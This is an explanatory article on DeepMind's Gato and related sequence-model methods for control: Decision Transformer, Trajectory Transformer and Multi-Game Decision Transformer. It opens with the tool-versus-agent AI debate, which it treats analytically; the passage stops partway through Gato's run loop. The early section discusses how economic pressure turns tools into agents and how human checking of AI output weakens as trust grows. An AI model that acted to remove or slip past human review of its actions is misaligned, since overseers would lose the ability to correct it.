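# DeepMind's Gato and the training of one sequence model as a generalist agent

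## Tool AI, agent AI and learning to act from recorded behaviour

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, presented in May 2022. With a single set of weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), it can chat, caption images, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes training it much like a language model, by feeding it long recorded sequences and adjusting the weights until it predicted well what came next. Most of those sequences were recordings of other AI systems playing games or moving simulated and real machines.

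Gato mattered to an argument, begun in 2012, about the form that advanced AI would take. A tool AI gives a person information or options and leaves the decision to them, while an agent AI chooses and carries out actions, typically towards a goal. Some readers took Gato as proof that a system trained only to predict becomes an agent when its training data includes agents' behaviour. Others saw it as a modest copy of existing programs that played games and controlled robots.

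### The map service and the driver

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. According to his summary, the institute expected such an AI to have a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and to reshape the world to increase that number, so it believed someone had to design a safe function first. He objected, among other things, that the institute had overlooked a simpler option.

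His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If he dislikes that route, he can change a setting and look at another, and he still does the driving.

He then described the difference as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then displays a summary of what A is, what would probably happen along the way and which other actions scored well, while the agent executes A. Only this second step differs, and he thought programmers could nearly always choose which version to write. Watson, IBM's quiz program, spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have shown its best candidates with a score beside each.

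Karnofsky concluded that tools should be the default picture of future general AI too, though he had less support for this claim. He pointed to existing software and to an intuition, which he said he did not hold with high confidence, that any intelligence must list and score possible actions before it executes one. If so, a programmer can always stop the system after it scores the actions and before it executes one.

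Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* and classified the proposal as a "planning Oracle". In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Karnofsky had tried to distinguish tools from oracles. He thought discussions of oracles assumed a confined agent with wants of its own, whereas a tool has no wants.

He had also heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theory too, so the remedy would be security against such people. This is a good reply to the institute, but it does not cover careful people who turn tools into agents to save themselves work. One such person, a system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, described writing programs to answer a question and,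 once they answered reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. The administrator admitted that it had taken "long experience and many errors" to stop such programs from making a mess.

Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, developed this observation into a general case, with one argument from economics and one from intelligence. The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed, and any further gain requires removing the supervisor. The human role also shrank in chess tournaments that paired people with programs. The people at first chose most of the moves, later picked among moves the programs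 suggested, and by about 2007 were losing games through their own mistakes. Similarly, people who use the map service want directions only because they want to reach a destination.

The second, more ambitious argument is that agents will also be better at the tool's own job. A system that can choose which data to collect, or how long to work on a hard case, learns more from the same effort. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which by Gwern's account brought it to professional level. It then surpassed all human players by playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof. An agent that chooses not to act is a tool, so the best agent can never do worse than the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

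The economic argument seems to me the stronger of the two, and people still make it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains the laboratories' later work on agents the same way, saying that users want agents and that they make business sense.

In the argument from intelligence, Gwern stretches the word "action" to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to weigh most heavily. A network can make such choices while a person still decides what to do with the output, so they don't undermine Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. On safety, the essay argues separately that a person who checks every answer can miss a dangerous one, and checks less as trust grows.

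OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) looked like especially pure tools. A user typed the beginning of a text and the model returned a likely continuation. The models weren't trained to raise a score or act on a world, and nothing happened after the output unless a person used it. Unlike Google Maps, which ranks routes by how good they are, GPT-3 ranked possible next pieces of text only by how likely they were. But people who pursue goals wrote much of the text they were trained on, and in a note added to his essay Gwern remarked on how well GPT-3 could "roleplay & imitate agents" through prediction alone. He had thought of planning inside a tool as mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3 do this.

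### What a recording of Pong can teach

Pong is a table-tennis video game from 1972. Each player moves a paddle up or down at one side of the screen and scores a point when the ball gets past the other paddle. The first player to reach 21 points wins. Suppose we have recordings of a few thousand games by a good player. At each moment $t$, the recording contains a screen $o_t$ (an observation), a button press $a_t$ (an action) and the change in score $r_t$ (a reward), which is nearly always 0 and otherwise +1 or −1.

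A full game recorded in this way is a trajectory. The return is the sum of its rewards, over the whole game or from a given moment to the end: $R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. A player who wins 21 to 15 has a return of 6. A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to its next action, usually by giving each action a probability, such as 70% for "up". A single screen does not show which way the ball is moving, so a good Pong policy also needs earlier screens. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) allow for this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* by letting the policy depend on the history of observations.

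Reinforcement learning trains a policy to raise its expected return. In the online form, the policy learns from games it plays itself. Andrej Karpathy (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains one such method with Pong. Suppose a network with random weights plays 100 games of 200 button presses each and wins 12. The method makes all 2,400 presses from the won games slightly more probable and all 17,600 from the lost games slightly less probable, and the network plays again. Many good presses in lost games become less probable, but over many games good presses occur more often in wins, so the errors average out. The method needs a lot of experience. Karpathy's small network played about 200,000 games, over three nights on a laptop, to become slightly better than the game's built-in opponent.

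This method does not use the recordings. Koehler (2017) points out in another Pong tutorial that anyone who has recorded expert games can train on them with ordinary supervised learning, using the screen as the input and the expert's button press as the label. This is called behavioural cloning, and it adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise the sum of $\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ over the recording. The online method above maximises nearly the same sum, but it uses the network's own button presses and gives each term a weight that is positive after a win and negative after a loss.

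Without that weight, the points have no effect on training. A clone of a good player plays well because the player did, and if the player twitches the paddle before every serve, the clone learns the twitch. Sooner or later, the clone misjudges a ball and leaves its paddle somewhere the player never would have. The recordings contain no screen like that, so its next press is more likely to be wrong as well.

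Levine and colleagues bound the number of mistakes a clone can be expected to make. Let $\epsilon$ be its rate of mistakes on situations like those in the recording and $H$ the number of steps. Even if every recorded action is the best possible, the bound grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If an expert can also label the situations that the clone itself gets into, it grows only with $H\epsilon$. For 1,000 presses and one mistake in a thousand, ignoring a constant, the first bound is 1,000 mistakes, so every press could be wrong, and the second is 1. In Pong every point starts with a fresh ball, so a clone may do far better than these worst-case bounds suggest.

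Offline reinforcement learning uses the same fixed recording but keeps the points, and it aims for the highest return rather than copying the recorded player. Suppose half the recordings come from a player who is good with high balls and half from one who is good with low balls. A clone trained on both will mix their strengths and faults. An offline method can in principle use the points to learn which player to follow for each ball, and so beat both. To do that, it must estimate what would have happened after presses the players did not make, without being able to try them. Levine and colleagues consider this the central difficulty, because the method has to judge behaviour unlike its data, where a trained network's estimates are least reliable. The method may also never find a winning shot that no recorded game contains.

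Language models add another way to treat the recording. They work on tokens, which are whole numbers that usually stand for words or parts of words. Tokens can also represent screen images and button presses, so a recorded game of Pong can become one long sequence of tokens. Next-token prediction trains a model to assign high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If the model assigned 90% to the button the player pressed, the penalty is about 0.1, and if it assigned 10%, the penalty is about 2.3.

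The usual network for this is the transformer, which at each position weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance and combines what they contain. It can use only the most recent tokens, up to a limit called its context window. For Pong, the window must hold at least two screens, because a single screen doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Reed and colleagues say that any general sequence model could work, and that they chose a transformer because it is simple and scales well.

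What the model learns depends on which tokens count towards the training loss. If the screens count, it learns how the game responds, for instance where a ball goes after it hits the edge of a paddle. If the points count, it learns who tends to score from a given position. If only the button presses count, next-token prediction is behavioural cloning conditioned on earlier steps. Reed and colleagues list Gato as a transformer for "behavior cloning".

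Gwern goes further and calls imitation a kind of offline reinforcement learning. It isn't under the definition Levine and colleagues use, because imitation training doesn't use return. But his point has some merit, since the recorded player was trying to win, and a close enough copy will also win.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a small set of new data. A model trained on a hundred other games, but never Pong, might need only a few recorded matches to play it passably, if what it learned about moving balls and paddles carries over. It might also need as many as a model trained from scratch, so the benefit has to be tested by experiment.

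A person read GPT-3's predicted text and decided what to do about it, but a predicted button press can go straight to the machine. Reed and colleagues describe a loop in which the model receives the screen and produces a button token, and the console carries out the press and returns a new screen. In Karnofsky's terms, this replaces the step that displays the answer with the step that executes it, without changing any of the model's weights. The first step also differs from Karnofsky's, because the model scores possible actions by how likely the recorded player was to take them, and there is no parameter P. His two programs do not settle what to call such a system, and Gato raised the question of what a predictor becomes when the sequence contains actions and a machine carries out its predictions.

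## Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer: control as sequence prediction

A model trained to imitate recorded Pong games plays at best about as well as the recorded players, because the points don't affect its training. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups found ways to use the points while still training only by prediction. Most gave the model the score as an input. The model then learns which button presses went with winning or losing, and a person can request winning play by entering a high score.

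### Rewards as commands

Reinforcement learning methods usually learn to predict rewards and then turn those predictions into actions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed the reverse. His network takes what he calls a command, typically to get a certain amount of reward within a certain time, and outputs an action.

The training examples are labeled in hindsight. If a player collected 3 points in the 400 steps between two moments in a recording, the action at the first moment becomes an example of how to earn 3 points in 400 steps, whatever the player was trying to do. The network learns to produce that action when it is in that situation and receives the command to earn 3 points in 400 steps. Every pair of moments yields an example, so a recording of 1,000 steps gives roughly half a million. The play doesn't have to be good, because bad play still provides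 correct examples of actions that lead to low scores.

Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. They define a behaviour function, which gives the probability of an action $a$ in a state $s$ (the situation at one step), given that the return over the next $d^h$ steps was $d^r$:

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = P(A = a \mid S = s,\; R_{d^h} = d^r)$$

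This is usually called return conditioning. In a very small world, you can find $B$ by counting what fraction of the recorded stretches that start in $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn $d^r$ begin with $a$. In one such world, action $a_1$ earns 2 points but leads to a state where the only available move loses 1 point, while action $a_2$ earns 1 point and ends the episode. The command "2 points in one step" gives $a_1$, and "1 point in one step" gives $a_2$. But "1 point in two steps" gives $a_1$, because it earns 2 points and the next move loses 1.

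In a larger world, most commands match no recorded stretch exactly, so Srivastava and colleagues train a network to approximate $B$ and rely on it to generalise. Their agent also gathers its own data, starting with random play. The algorithm stores the episodes with the highest returns, trains the network on them, and then issues new commands that ask for returns between their average and one standard deviation above it. On a simulated moon landing, the agent did about as well as DQN, DeepMind's method for learning Atari games, though another standard method, A2C, learned faster. It beat both at dodging fireballs in a shooting game, but was slower than the competing methods at balancing a double pendulum.

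These results are mixed, but in a test after training, the researchers gave one moon-landing agent a range of commands, and the returns it obtained had a correlation of about 0.98 with the returns requested. One network had learned policies ranging from poor to good, and the command selected among them. Results varied widely between runs when the researchers appended the command to the other inputs. Training became more reliable when they let the command multiply signals inside the network, which makes it harder for the network to become an ordinary behavioral clone, whose actions don't depend on the command.

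### Decision Transformer

According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the idea has worked best with transformers and fixed recordings. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) combines the two. It drops the time limit and keeps only the return from step $t$ to the end of the episode, which it calls the return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$.

A Pong player who will win 21 to 15 starts with a return-to-go of 6. At 10 to 12, the same player still has 11 points to win and 3 to lose, so the return-to-go is 8. A program can compute these numbers for every step, because the recording already contains the end of the game. It then writes the recording as

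$$\dots,\; \hat{R}_t,\; s_t,\; a_t,\; \hat{R}_{t+1},\; s_{t+1},\; a_{t+1},\; \dots$$

where $s_t$ is the state, in Pong the recent screens. The order matters. When the transformer predicts $a_t$, the tokens before it give the return that the player went on to collect, the current state and the previous steps.

For training, the researchers cut stretches of $K$ steps out of the recordings and minimise

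$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log P_\theta\left(a_t \mid \hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \dots, \hat{R}_t, s_t\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. For actions that are real numbers, such as the force of a motor, they use the squared error instead. Only the actions count towards the loss, because predicting states and returns as well did not improve performance. Without the $\hat{R}$ terms, this is behavioural cloning with a memory. A press from a lost game counts as much as one from a won game, and the difference between them lies only in the number next to it.

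At run time there is no recording from which to compute the return-to-go, so a person supplies the first one. For Pong the researchers chose 20, about the best in their data. The model receives this number with the first screen. After each button press, the program subtracts the reward from the request,

$$\hat{R}_{t+1} = \hat{R}_t - r_t$$

and repeats the cycle until the game ends. After a point won, the request falls to 19, and after a point lost it rises to 21.

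This arithmetic causes a small problem. If the opponent takes the first two points, the request becomes 22, which is impossible in Pong, so the model has to extrapolate. For this reason, Srivastava and colleagues cap the request at an estimate of the highest possible return, while the pseudocode of Chen and colleagues has no cap. Return conditioning can fail more seriously in games with a lot of chance, where a high recorded return may come from luck.

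### Short paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues introduce the method with the task of finding the shortest route to a goal through a network of 20 nodes with one-way connections. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 at every other node, so the return-to-go at a node is minus the number of moves still needed. The training data is 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, none of them directed toward the goal.

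Two made-up walks show how this can produce short paths. One goes from A to C to B to D to the goal, so the returns-to-go are −4 at A, −3 at C, −2 at B and −1 at D. The other goes from E to C to the goal, with returns-to-go of −2 at E and −1 at C. At A, the only return in the data is −4, and it is paired with a move to C. At C, a return of −3 is paired with a move to B, and a return of −1 with a move to the goal. If the model conditions on −1 at C, it completes the route A, C, goal, which neither walk took.

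For this to work, something has to pick −1 at C. The researchers let the model predict the return-to-go as well as the action, and multiply its probabilities by a preference for short paths:

$$P(\hat{R}_t) \propto P_{\text{model}}(\hat{R}_t) \times (T + 1 - \ell)^{10}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of moves a return represents, and $T$ is 10. At C, the return of −1 gets a factor of $10^{10}$ and the return of −3 a factor of $8^{10}$, so the short path gains about nine times as much weight. The model must also have learned to treat C the same way however a walk reached it.

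The generated paths were nearly as short as the best possible ones. In 15.8% of cases, the model joined pieces of different walks into a new path. The other paths already appeared in the data, so the model mostly found good stretches among many random ones.

The ordinary run-time loop would not have found the short route in the made-up case. Starting from −4 at A, subtracting the reward of −1 gives a request of −3 at C, and the model goes on to B. Asking for −2 at A would not reliably fix this, because no walk from A had that return. Finding the short path depends on choosing the return afresh at every node, which Chen and colleagues did only in the puzzle. Their main experiments subtract each reward from the requested return, so the puzzle illustrates what return conditioning could do but is weaker evidence about the method they tested.

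### Results against offline reinforcement learning

The main comparison in those tests was with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method. CQL uses temporal-difference learning, which trains an estimate of the return after each action to match the reward received plus the estimate for the next step. Errors can therefore spread from one estimate to another, and when training uses only recorded data, the method tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from that data. CQL counters this by keeping its estimates deliberately low.

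For Atari, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 steps of play per game, 1% of the steps from a DQN agent's training. The scores below are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is a professional gamer's score. Those for Decision Transformer and the behavior-cloning model are averages over three training runs.

| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
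| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

*Decision Transformer* describes these results as competitive with CQL on three of the four games. That is fair, but the evidence is weak. None of these methods learned to play Seaquest, the Breakout scores varied by almost 100 points between runs, and CQL scored far higher on Qbert.

The other tests come from D4RL, a collection of recordings of simulated robots. Three of the robots run or hop, and each has three sets of recordings: one from a mediocre policy, one made throughout the training of such a policy, and one that mixes mediocre and expert behaviour. On a scale where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine sets, CQL 63.9 and behavioural cloning 47.7.

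Decision Transformer's lead over CQL depended on which CQL scores were used. Chen and colleagues had copied theirs from the paper that introduced CQL. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) uses scores from a later publication, where CQL averages 77.6 on the same nine datasets. Most of the difference between the two sets of scores comes from the recordings of whole training runs, where CQL's score for the hopping robot, for example, rises from 48.6 to 95.0. Against the later scores, Decision Transformer is slightly behind, which still seems a respectable result for a method that estimates no values.

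Decision Transformer has a clear advantage when rewards come late. When Chen and colleagues withheld all reward until the end of each episode, CQL's score on the hopping robot's mixed recordings fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. They also tested a game with three rooms, in which reaching the door in the last room earns a reward only if the player picked up a key in the first. Trained on 1,000 games of random play, Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time and CQL 13.1%. The return-to-go links the early action directly to the final outcome, so the reward doesn't have to pass through a long chain of estimates.

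Imitating only the good episodes might explain much of this. Chen and colleagues tested the idea by comparing their model with a clone trained only on the episodes with the highest returns. In the key game, a clone of the successful episodes reached 69.9%. On eight sets of robot recordings, a clone of the best tenth averaged 56.7 and Decision Transformer 56.1. On Atari, though, a tenth of an already small data set was far too little, and such a clone scored 2.5 in Pong against Decision Transformer's 106.1. The return input seems to work mainly as a label that sorts the data. It lets the model learn about the game from all the episodes and then behave like the good ones. Cloning the best episodes also has a practical drawback, since the only way to find the best fraction to keep is to try several in the game itself.

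Decision Transformer relied on earlier steps more than one would expect. Its Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 when it had only the current step, even though that step included several frames and so showed the ball's direction. The researchers suggest that earlier steps help the model identify which of the many recorded policies it is continuing.

### Trajectory Transformer and planning by prediction

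Janner and colleagues released the Trajectory Transformer in the same month as Decision Transformer. It predicts every state, action and reward in the recording, whereas Decision Transformer, in its main form, does not predict what happens after an action.

The Trajectory Transformer first turns a robot's measurements into tokens. A joint angle or a velocity is a real number, while a language model picks each token from a fixed list. The method therefore divides the range of each measurement into 100 intervals and replaces each value with the number of its interval. In the uniform version, all intervals are equally wide, so a velocity that runs from −10 to 10 gets intervals of 0.2. In the quantile version, each interval contains the same number of data points, which makes the intervals narrow where the data is dense. On the mixed recordings of a running robot called HalfCheetah, the quantile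 version scored 95.0 and the uniform version 40.8, because the velocities ranged so widely that equal intervals could not reproduce the precise movements required.

If a state has $N$ measurements and an action has $M$ parts, each step takes $N + M + 1$ tokens, with one for the reward. A robot with 11 measurements and 3 motors would need 15. The model predicts them one at a time, and the loss is the sum over all of them:

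$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P_\theta(s_t^i \mid \cdot) + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P_\theta(a_t^j \mid \cdot) + \log P_\theta(r_t \mid \cdot)\right)$$

The dot stands for all earlier tokens. The sequence includes both the robot's movements and the world's responses, so the model can continue it without a real robot. Janner and colleagues had it generate 100 time steps of a simulated humanoid and could not tell the result from the real simulation by eye. They could not keep an established type of predictive model accurate for more than a few dozen steps.

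The planning method, beam search, also comes from language models. It looks for a probable sentence by repeatedly extending partial sentences with possible next tokens and keeping a fixed number of the most probable ones. Used the same way on a robot's recording, it finds a probable continuation, so the robot imitates the recorded policy.

To plan for reward, Janner and colleagues change which candidates the search keeps. They add the return-to-go to each step for the model to predict. The search extends each candidate one whole step at a time, with a probable action and the predicted next state, reward and return-to-go. It then keeps the candidates with the highest total of predicted rewards so far plus predicted return-to-go. In the standard setting, it keeps 256 candidates and looks 15 steps ahead. The robot carries out the first action of the best candidate, and the search starts again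 from the actual resulting state.

The planner needs the return-to-go estimate because it plans only 15 steps ahead. A plan may earn nothing in those steps and still put the robot in a good position, and without the estimate the search would discard it. The estimate describes how well the recorded policy would have done from there, which is not quite the right quantity, since the planner should do better. Janner and colleagues find it a good enough guide for most of these tasks.

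A search that could try any action would soon find some for which the model wrongly predicts a high reward, which is the offline difficulty that Levine and colleagues described. The planner mostly avoids this because it takes its candidate actions from the model's predictions of the recorded behaviour, which keeps the search close to the data without an added penalty.

Both of Karnofsky's programs first calculate the action that maximises a parameter P given a data set. The planner does the same calculation, with predicted reward as P. A programmer could show the surviving candidates to a person instead of sending the best one to the motors. Decision Transformer gives a person much less to inspect, because it outputs only a probability for each button, without predicting what would happen after pressing it.

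On the nine sets of robot recordings, the quantile version averaged 78.9, slightly ahead of the newer CQL figure of 77.6 and Decision Transformer's 74.7. A harder test put a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where only reaching the goal earns a reward and a method has to combine parts of several unsuccessful runs. Decision Transformer averaged 11.8, barely above behavior cloning's 10.9, and scored 0 on all the medium and large mazes. A newer temporal-difference method averaged 63.2. Janner and colleagues reached 84.0 when they used that method's value estimates to guide their own search.

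So joining paths worked in the 20-node puzzle, but return conditioning alone was not enough to do it in the larger mazes. Janner and colleagues draw a similar lesson, and suggest that their idea may be most practical when sequence prediction is combined with the older methods. Their planner could also take several seconds to choose one action when the context window was large, which is too slow for real-time control of most machines.

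### One model for 41 Atari games

Chen and colleagues set the requested return separately for each game. They used 20 for Pong and 90 for Breakout, about the highest returns in the training data, but 2,500 for Qbert and 1,450 for Seaquest, about five times the highest. On HalfCheetah, requesting half of an expert's return worked better than requesting all of it. Anyone who wants one model to play dozens of games would prefer not to search for the right number in each.

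*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for it. The Google Research team trained one transformer on 41 Atari games and held back 5 others. The data covers two complete training runs of a DQN agent for each game, from early unskilled play to its final skill level, and totals 4.1 billion steps.

The design's most important difference from Decision Transformer is that the return comes after the screen in the sequence instead of before it, so the model can learn to predict the return from the screen. The design also divides each screen into 36 square patches, followed by one token each for the return, the action and the reward. The model takes in four of these groups at a time, or 156 tokens. The data records every reward only as −1, 0 or +1, and the program rounds returns to whole numbers between −20 and 100, which puts the games on a common scale.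 The loss covers returns, actions and rewards, but not screens.

At each step the model first gives a probability for every possible return $R$, based on how such situations turned out in the recordings. Most of those players were not very good, so sampling from these probabilities would give mediocre play. Lee and colleagues instead sample the return after shifting the probabilities upwards:

$$\log P(R \mid \text{expert}) = \log P_\theta(R) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}} + \text{constant}$$

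with $\kappa = 10$, $R_{\text{low}} = -20$ and $R_{\text{high}} = 100$. The added term comes from Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the probability of expert play grows exponentially with the return. Every 12 extra points multiply a return's weight by $e$, about 2.7. Suppose the model gives a return of 10 a probability of 70%, a return of 34 almost 30%, and a return of 94 one in a million. After the shift, 34 has a probability of about 76%, while 94 is still at less than a tenth of a percent.

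The model then predicts an action to go with the sampled return and repeats the whole procedure at the next step. It doesn't need to be told a game's scale, because in a game where nobody scored much, it gives large returns almost no probability, and the shift toward high returns is too weak to make up for that. The method resembles the preference for short paths in Chen and colleagues' puzzle, but it is applied at every step of a real game. Lee and colleagues found that drawing 128 returns and taking the highest worked about as well.

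The largest model, with 200 million weights, scored 126% of human level, averaged over the middle half of the games to limit the effect of extreme scores. Its training data scored 101% by the same measure. Lee and colleagues also trained a behavioural cloning model that was identical except that it had no return token, and the return-conditioned model beat it in 31 of the 41 games. An online reinforcement learning agent trained on all the games at once had a median score of 68%, and the researchers struggled to get good results from CQL. Agents trained for a single game still performed best.

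Performance improved with model size. Five training runs of a model with 40 million weights averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The increase to 126% is much larger than that variation, although the larger model had only one run. The other methods improved much more slowly with size or stopped improving, and CQL gained nothing from larger networks. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the instability of temporal-difference training, but their CQL agent also used a different kind of network, so the architecture could also explain the result.

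They also fine-tuned the models on 1% of the recordings for each of the five unseen games, including Pong. The return-conditioned model did best in all five, and its larger versions did better than its smaller ones. CQL trained from scratch on the same small sample did worse than every method pretrained on the 41 other games. This is some evidence of transfer, though the games all share the same screen format and the same 18 possible actions.

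When the researchers repeated the comparison using only the best tenth of the episodes, the clone improved but the return-conditioned model got worse. The return-conditioned model trained on all the data still beat the clone trained on the best tenth, so the bad episodes evidently helped it learn the 41 games. Lee and colleagues contrast this with Gato, released in the same month, which was trained on control data almost entirely from near-optimal play and needed an expert's trajectory as a prompt.

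## How Gato was built and how well it performed

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer could treat its 41 Atari games alike because they share one screen format and one set of 18 actions. Gato's data included web pages, captioned photographs, button presses, and the joint angles and motor commands of many simulated robots and one real one. Reed and colleagues wanted to train on the widest variety of relevant data possible, so they first had to convert all of it to a common format.

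### Turning everything into tokens

Text was easy to encode because language models already had a standard method. A program called SentencePiece splits text into subwords (words and parts of words) from a list of 32,000, and replaces each with its number, from 0 to 31,999. Button presses and other discrete values are already whole numbers, and Gato uses them unchanged, in a range from 0 to 1,023. This range overlaps with the one for text, so the number 3 can stand for a button or a subword, and the model has to infer which from the rest of the sequence.

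Continuous values, such as the angle of a joint or the torque (turning force) of a motor, take more work. Gato divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins, each about 0.002 wide, and numbers them from 32,000 to 33,023, just above the text. A torque of 0.25 falls in bin

$$\left\lfloor \frac{0.25 - (-1)}{2} \times 1024 \right\rfloor = 640$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, so its token is 32,000 + 640 = 32,640. When the model itself produces token 32,640, a program reverses the calculation and sends the motor a torque of about 0.25. The bins are ten times finer than the 100 equal intervals that the uniform version of the Trajectory Transformer would place on the same range.

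Every action in Gato's data lies between −1 and 1, but a robot's measurements can be much larger. Reed and colleagues compress those with mu-law encoding, a formula from audio processing:

$$F(x) = \text{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\log(100\,|x| + 1)}{\log(100 \times 256 + 1)}$$

Here $\text{sgn}(x)$ is 1 for positive values and −1 for negative ones. The formula maps measurements between −256 and 256 into the range from −1 to 1, and the program clips anything outside that range. Small values get most of the bins. An increase from 1 to 10 crosses about 116 bins, while an increase from 100 to 101 crosses half a bin.

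Gato cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and reads them row by row, without converting them to whole numbers as it does with other data. A transformer works internally with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Gato looks up the vector for a text or action token in a table it learns during training, but uses a small image-processing network to compute the vector for an image patch from its pixels. It then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. Each patch takes up one place in the sequence, like any other token.

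A recorded step then consists of the observation, a separator and the action. If the observation contains $k$ text tokens, $m$ image patches and $n$ other values, and the action has $A$ parts, a recording of $T$ steps has length

$$L = T\,(k + m + n + 1 + A)$$

Reed and colleagues do not give the size of their Atari images, but their appendix works through an example of 80 by 64 pixels. In a GitHub discussion, a programmer trying to rebuild Gato took this to be the Atari size. An image of that size has 5 × 4 = 20 patches. With a separator and one button press, each step would take 22 tokens, so Gato's context window of 1,024 tokens would hold 46 steps. If each press lasts four frames of the game, as is common in Atari research, 46 steps cover about three seconds of play. This is more than ten times as many steps as the Multi-Game Decision Transformer could process at once, but still a small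 part of a game of Pong.

The window covers even less time for the real robot. The robot's recordings contain 980 million tokens in 15,700 episodes of 400 steps, or about 156 tokens per step, most of them from two camera images. The window holds six steps, which last 0.3 seconds at 20 steps per second.

### Predicting only text and actions

Training uses sequences of 1,024 tokens, which the program cuts at random from longer documents and episodes. For one sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{1024}$, the loss is

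$$-\sum_{i=1}^{1024} m_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_i$. The loss for a batch is the sum over its sequences. This is the ordinary penalty of a language model apart from the mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the token is text or part of a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. The model reads images, joint angles and other non-text observations, but it pays no penalty for failing to predict them. Reed and colleagues mention predicting them as a possible direction for future work.

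The mask leaves about 46 of the 1,024 tokens to predict in an Atari sequence, one for each button press, and all 1,024 in a sequence of plain text. By this count, the main text collection accounted for more than seven times as many predictions as the two Atari collections, although it made up only 6.7% of the training sequences and they made up 19.5%.

Because of the mask, Gato never learned to output what the screen will show after a button press. It may internally represent something about how a ball moves, if that helps it predict the next press, but it can't be used to simulate two options and compare them, as the Trajectory Transformer's planner does. The network itself could be trained to make such predictions. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) describes a model based on Gato's architecture that predicts how the world will respond to actions. A planner uses those predictions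 to choose an action, carries it out, and then plans again. Gato itself served only as a behavioural cloning policy in all of its control tasks.

Gato's training sequences leave out rewards, although the recordings contain them. Reed and colleagues used rewards only before training, to decide which episodes to keep. They recorded most of their experts, usually reinforcement learning agents, while those agents were still learning, so the recordings include a lot of poor early play. For each task they calculated an expert return, which is the expert's best average return over 1,000 consecutive episodes, or over a tenth of the recorded episodes if that was fewer. Averaging over many episodes keeps one lucky episode from setting the standard. They found it effective to train only on episodes with at least 80% of the expert return. For example, if an agent's best 1,000 consecutive games averaged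 5,000 points, the filter kept games of 4,000 points or more.

Decision Transformer needed no such filter because it received the return as an input. Gato did not receive the return, so without the filter it would have imitated bad games as readily as good ones. The filter is simple and avoids the search for a suitable target return in each of several hundred tasks. But it discards the bad episodes, which had helped the Multi-Game Decision Transformer learn. Reed and colleagues say they chose purely supervised training for simplicity, and that in principle one could also train Gato with offline or online reinforcement learning.

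### Demonstrations as prompts

A model that handles hundreds of tasks needs information about which one to perform. The Atari screen usually shows which game is running, but other tasks look similar at the start. In Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the arm may have to open a drawer in one task and press a button in another.

Reed and colleagues used demonstrations, rather than task numbers, to show the model which task to perform. They borrowed this approach from language models, which can pick up a task from text placed before the question. In a quarter of the training sequences, they put a piece of another episode in front, from the same expert on the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode and often showed the finished result, such as an open drawer, while the other half came from random points. The model could therefore lower its loss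 by using the demonstration to work out what the expert was doing in the rest of the sequence.

*RoboCat* (2023) describes a later generalist agent for robot arms that uses this idea more directly, taking a picture of the finished task as its instruction. A picture takes up far less of the sequence than a demonstration, but it only works for tasks recognisable from their end state.

To run Gato on a task, a program first converts a successful demonstration into tokens and gives the model the first 1,024 of them. It then follows a loop:

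1. The environment, such as a game console or a robot simulator, returns an observation. The program converts it into tokens and adds them to the sequence with a separator.
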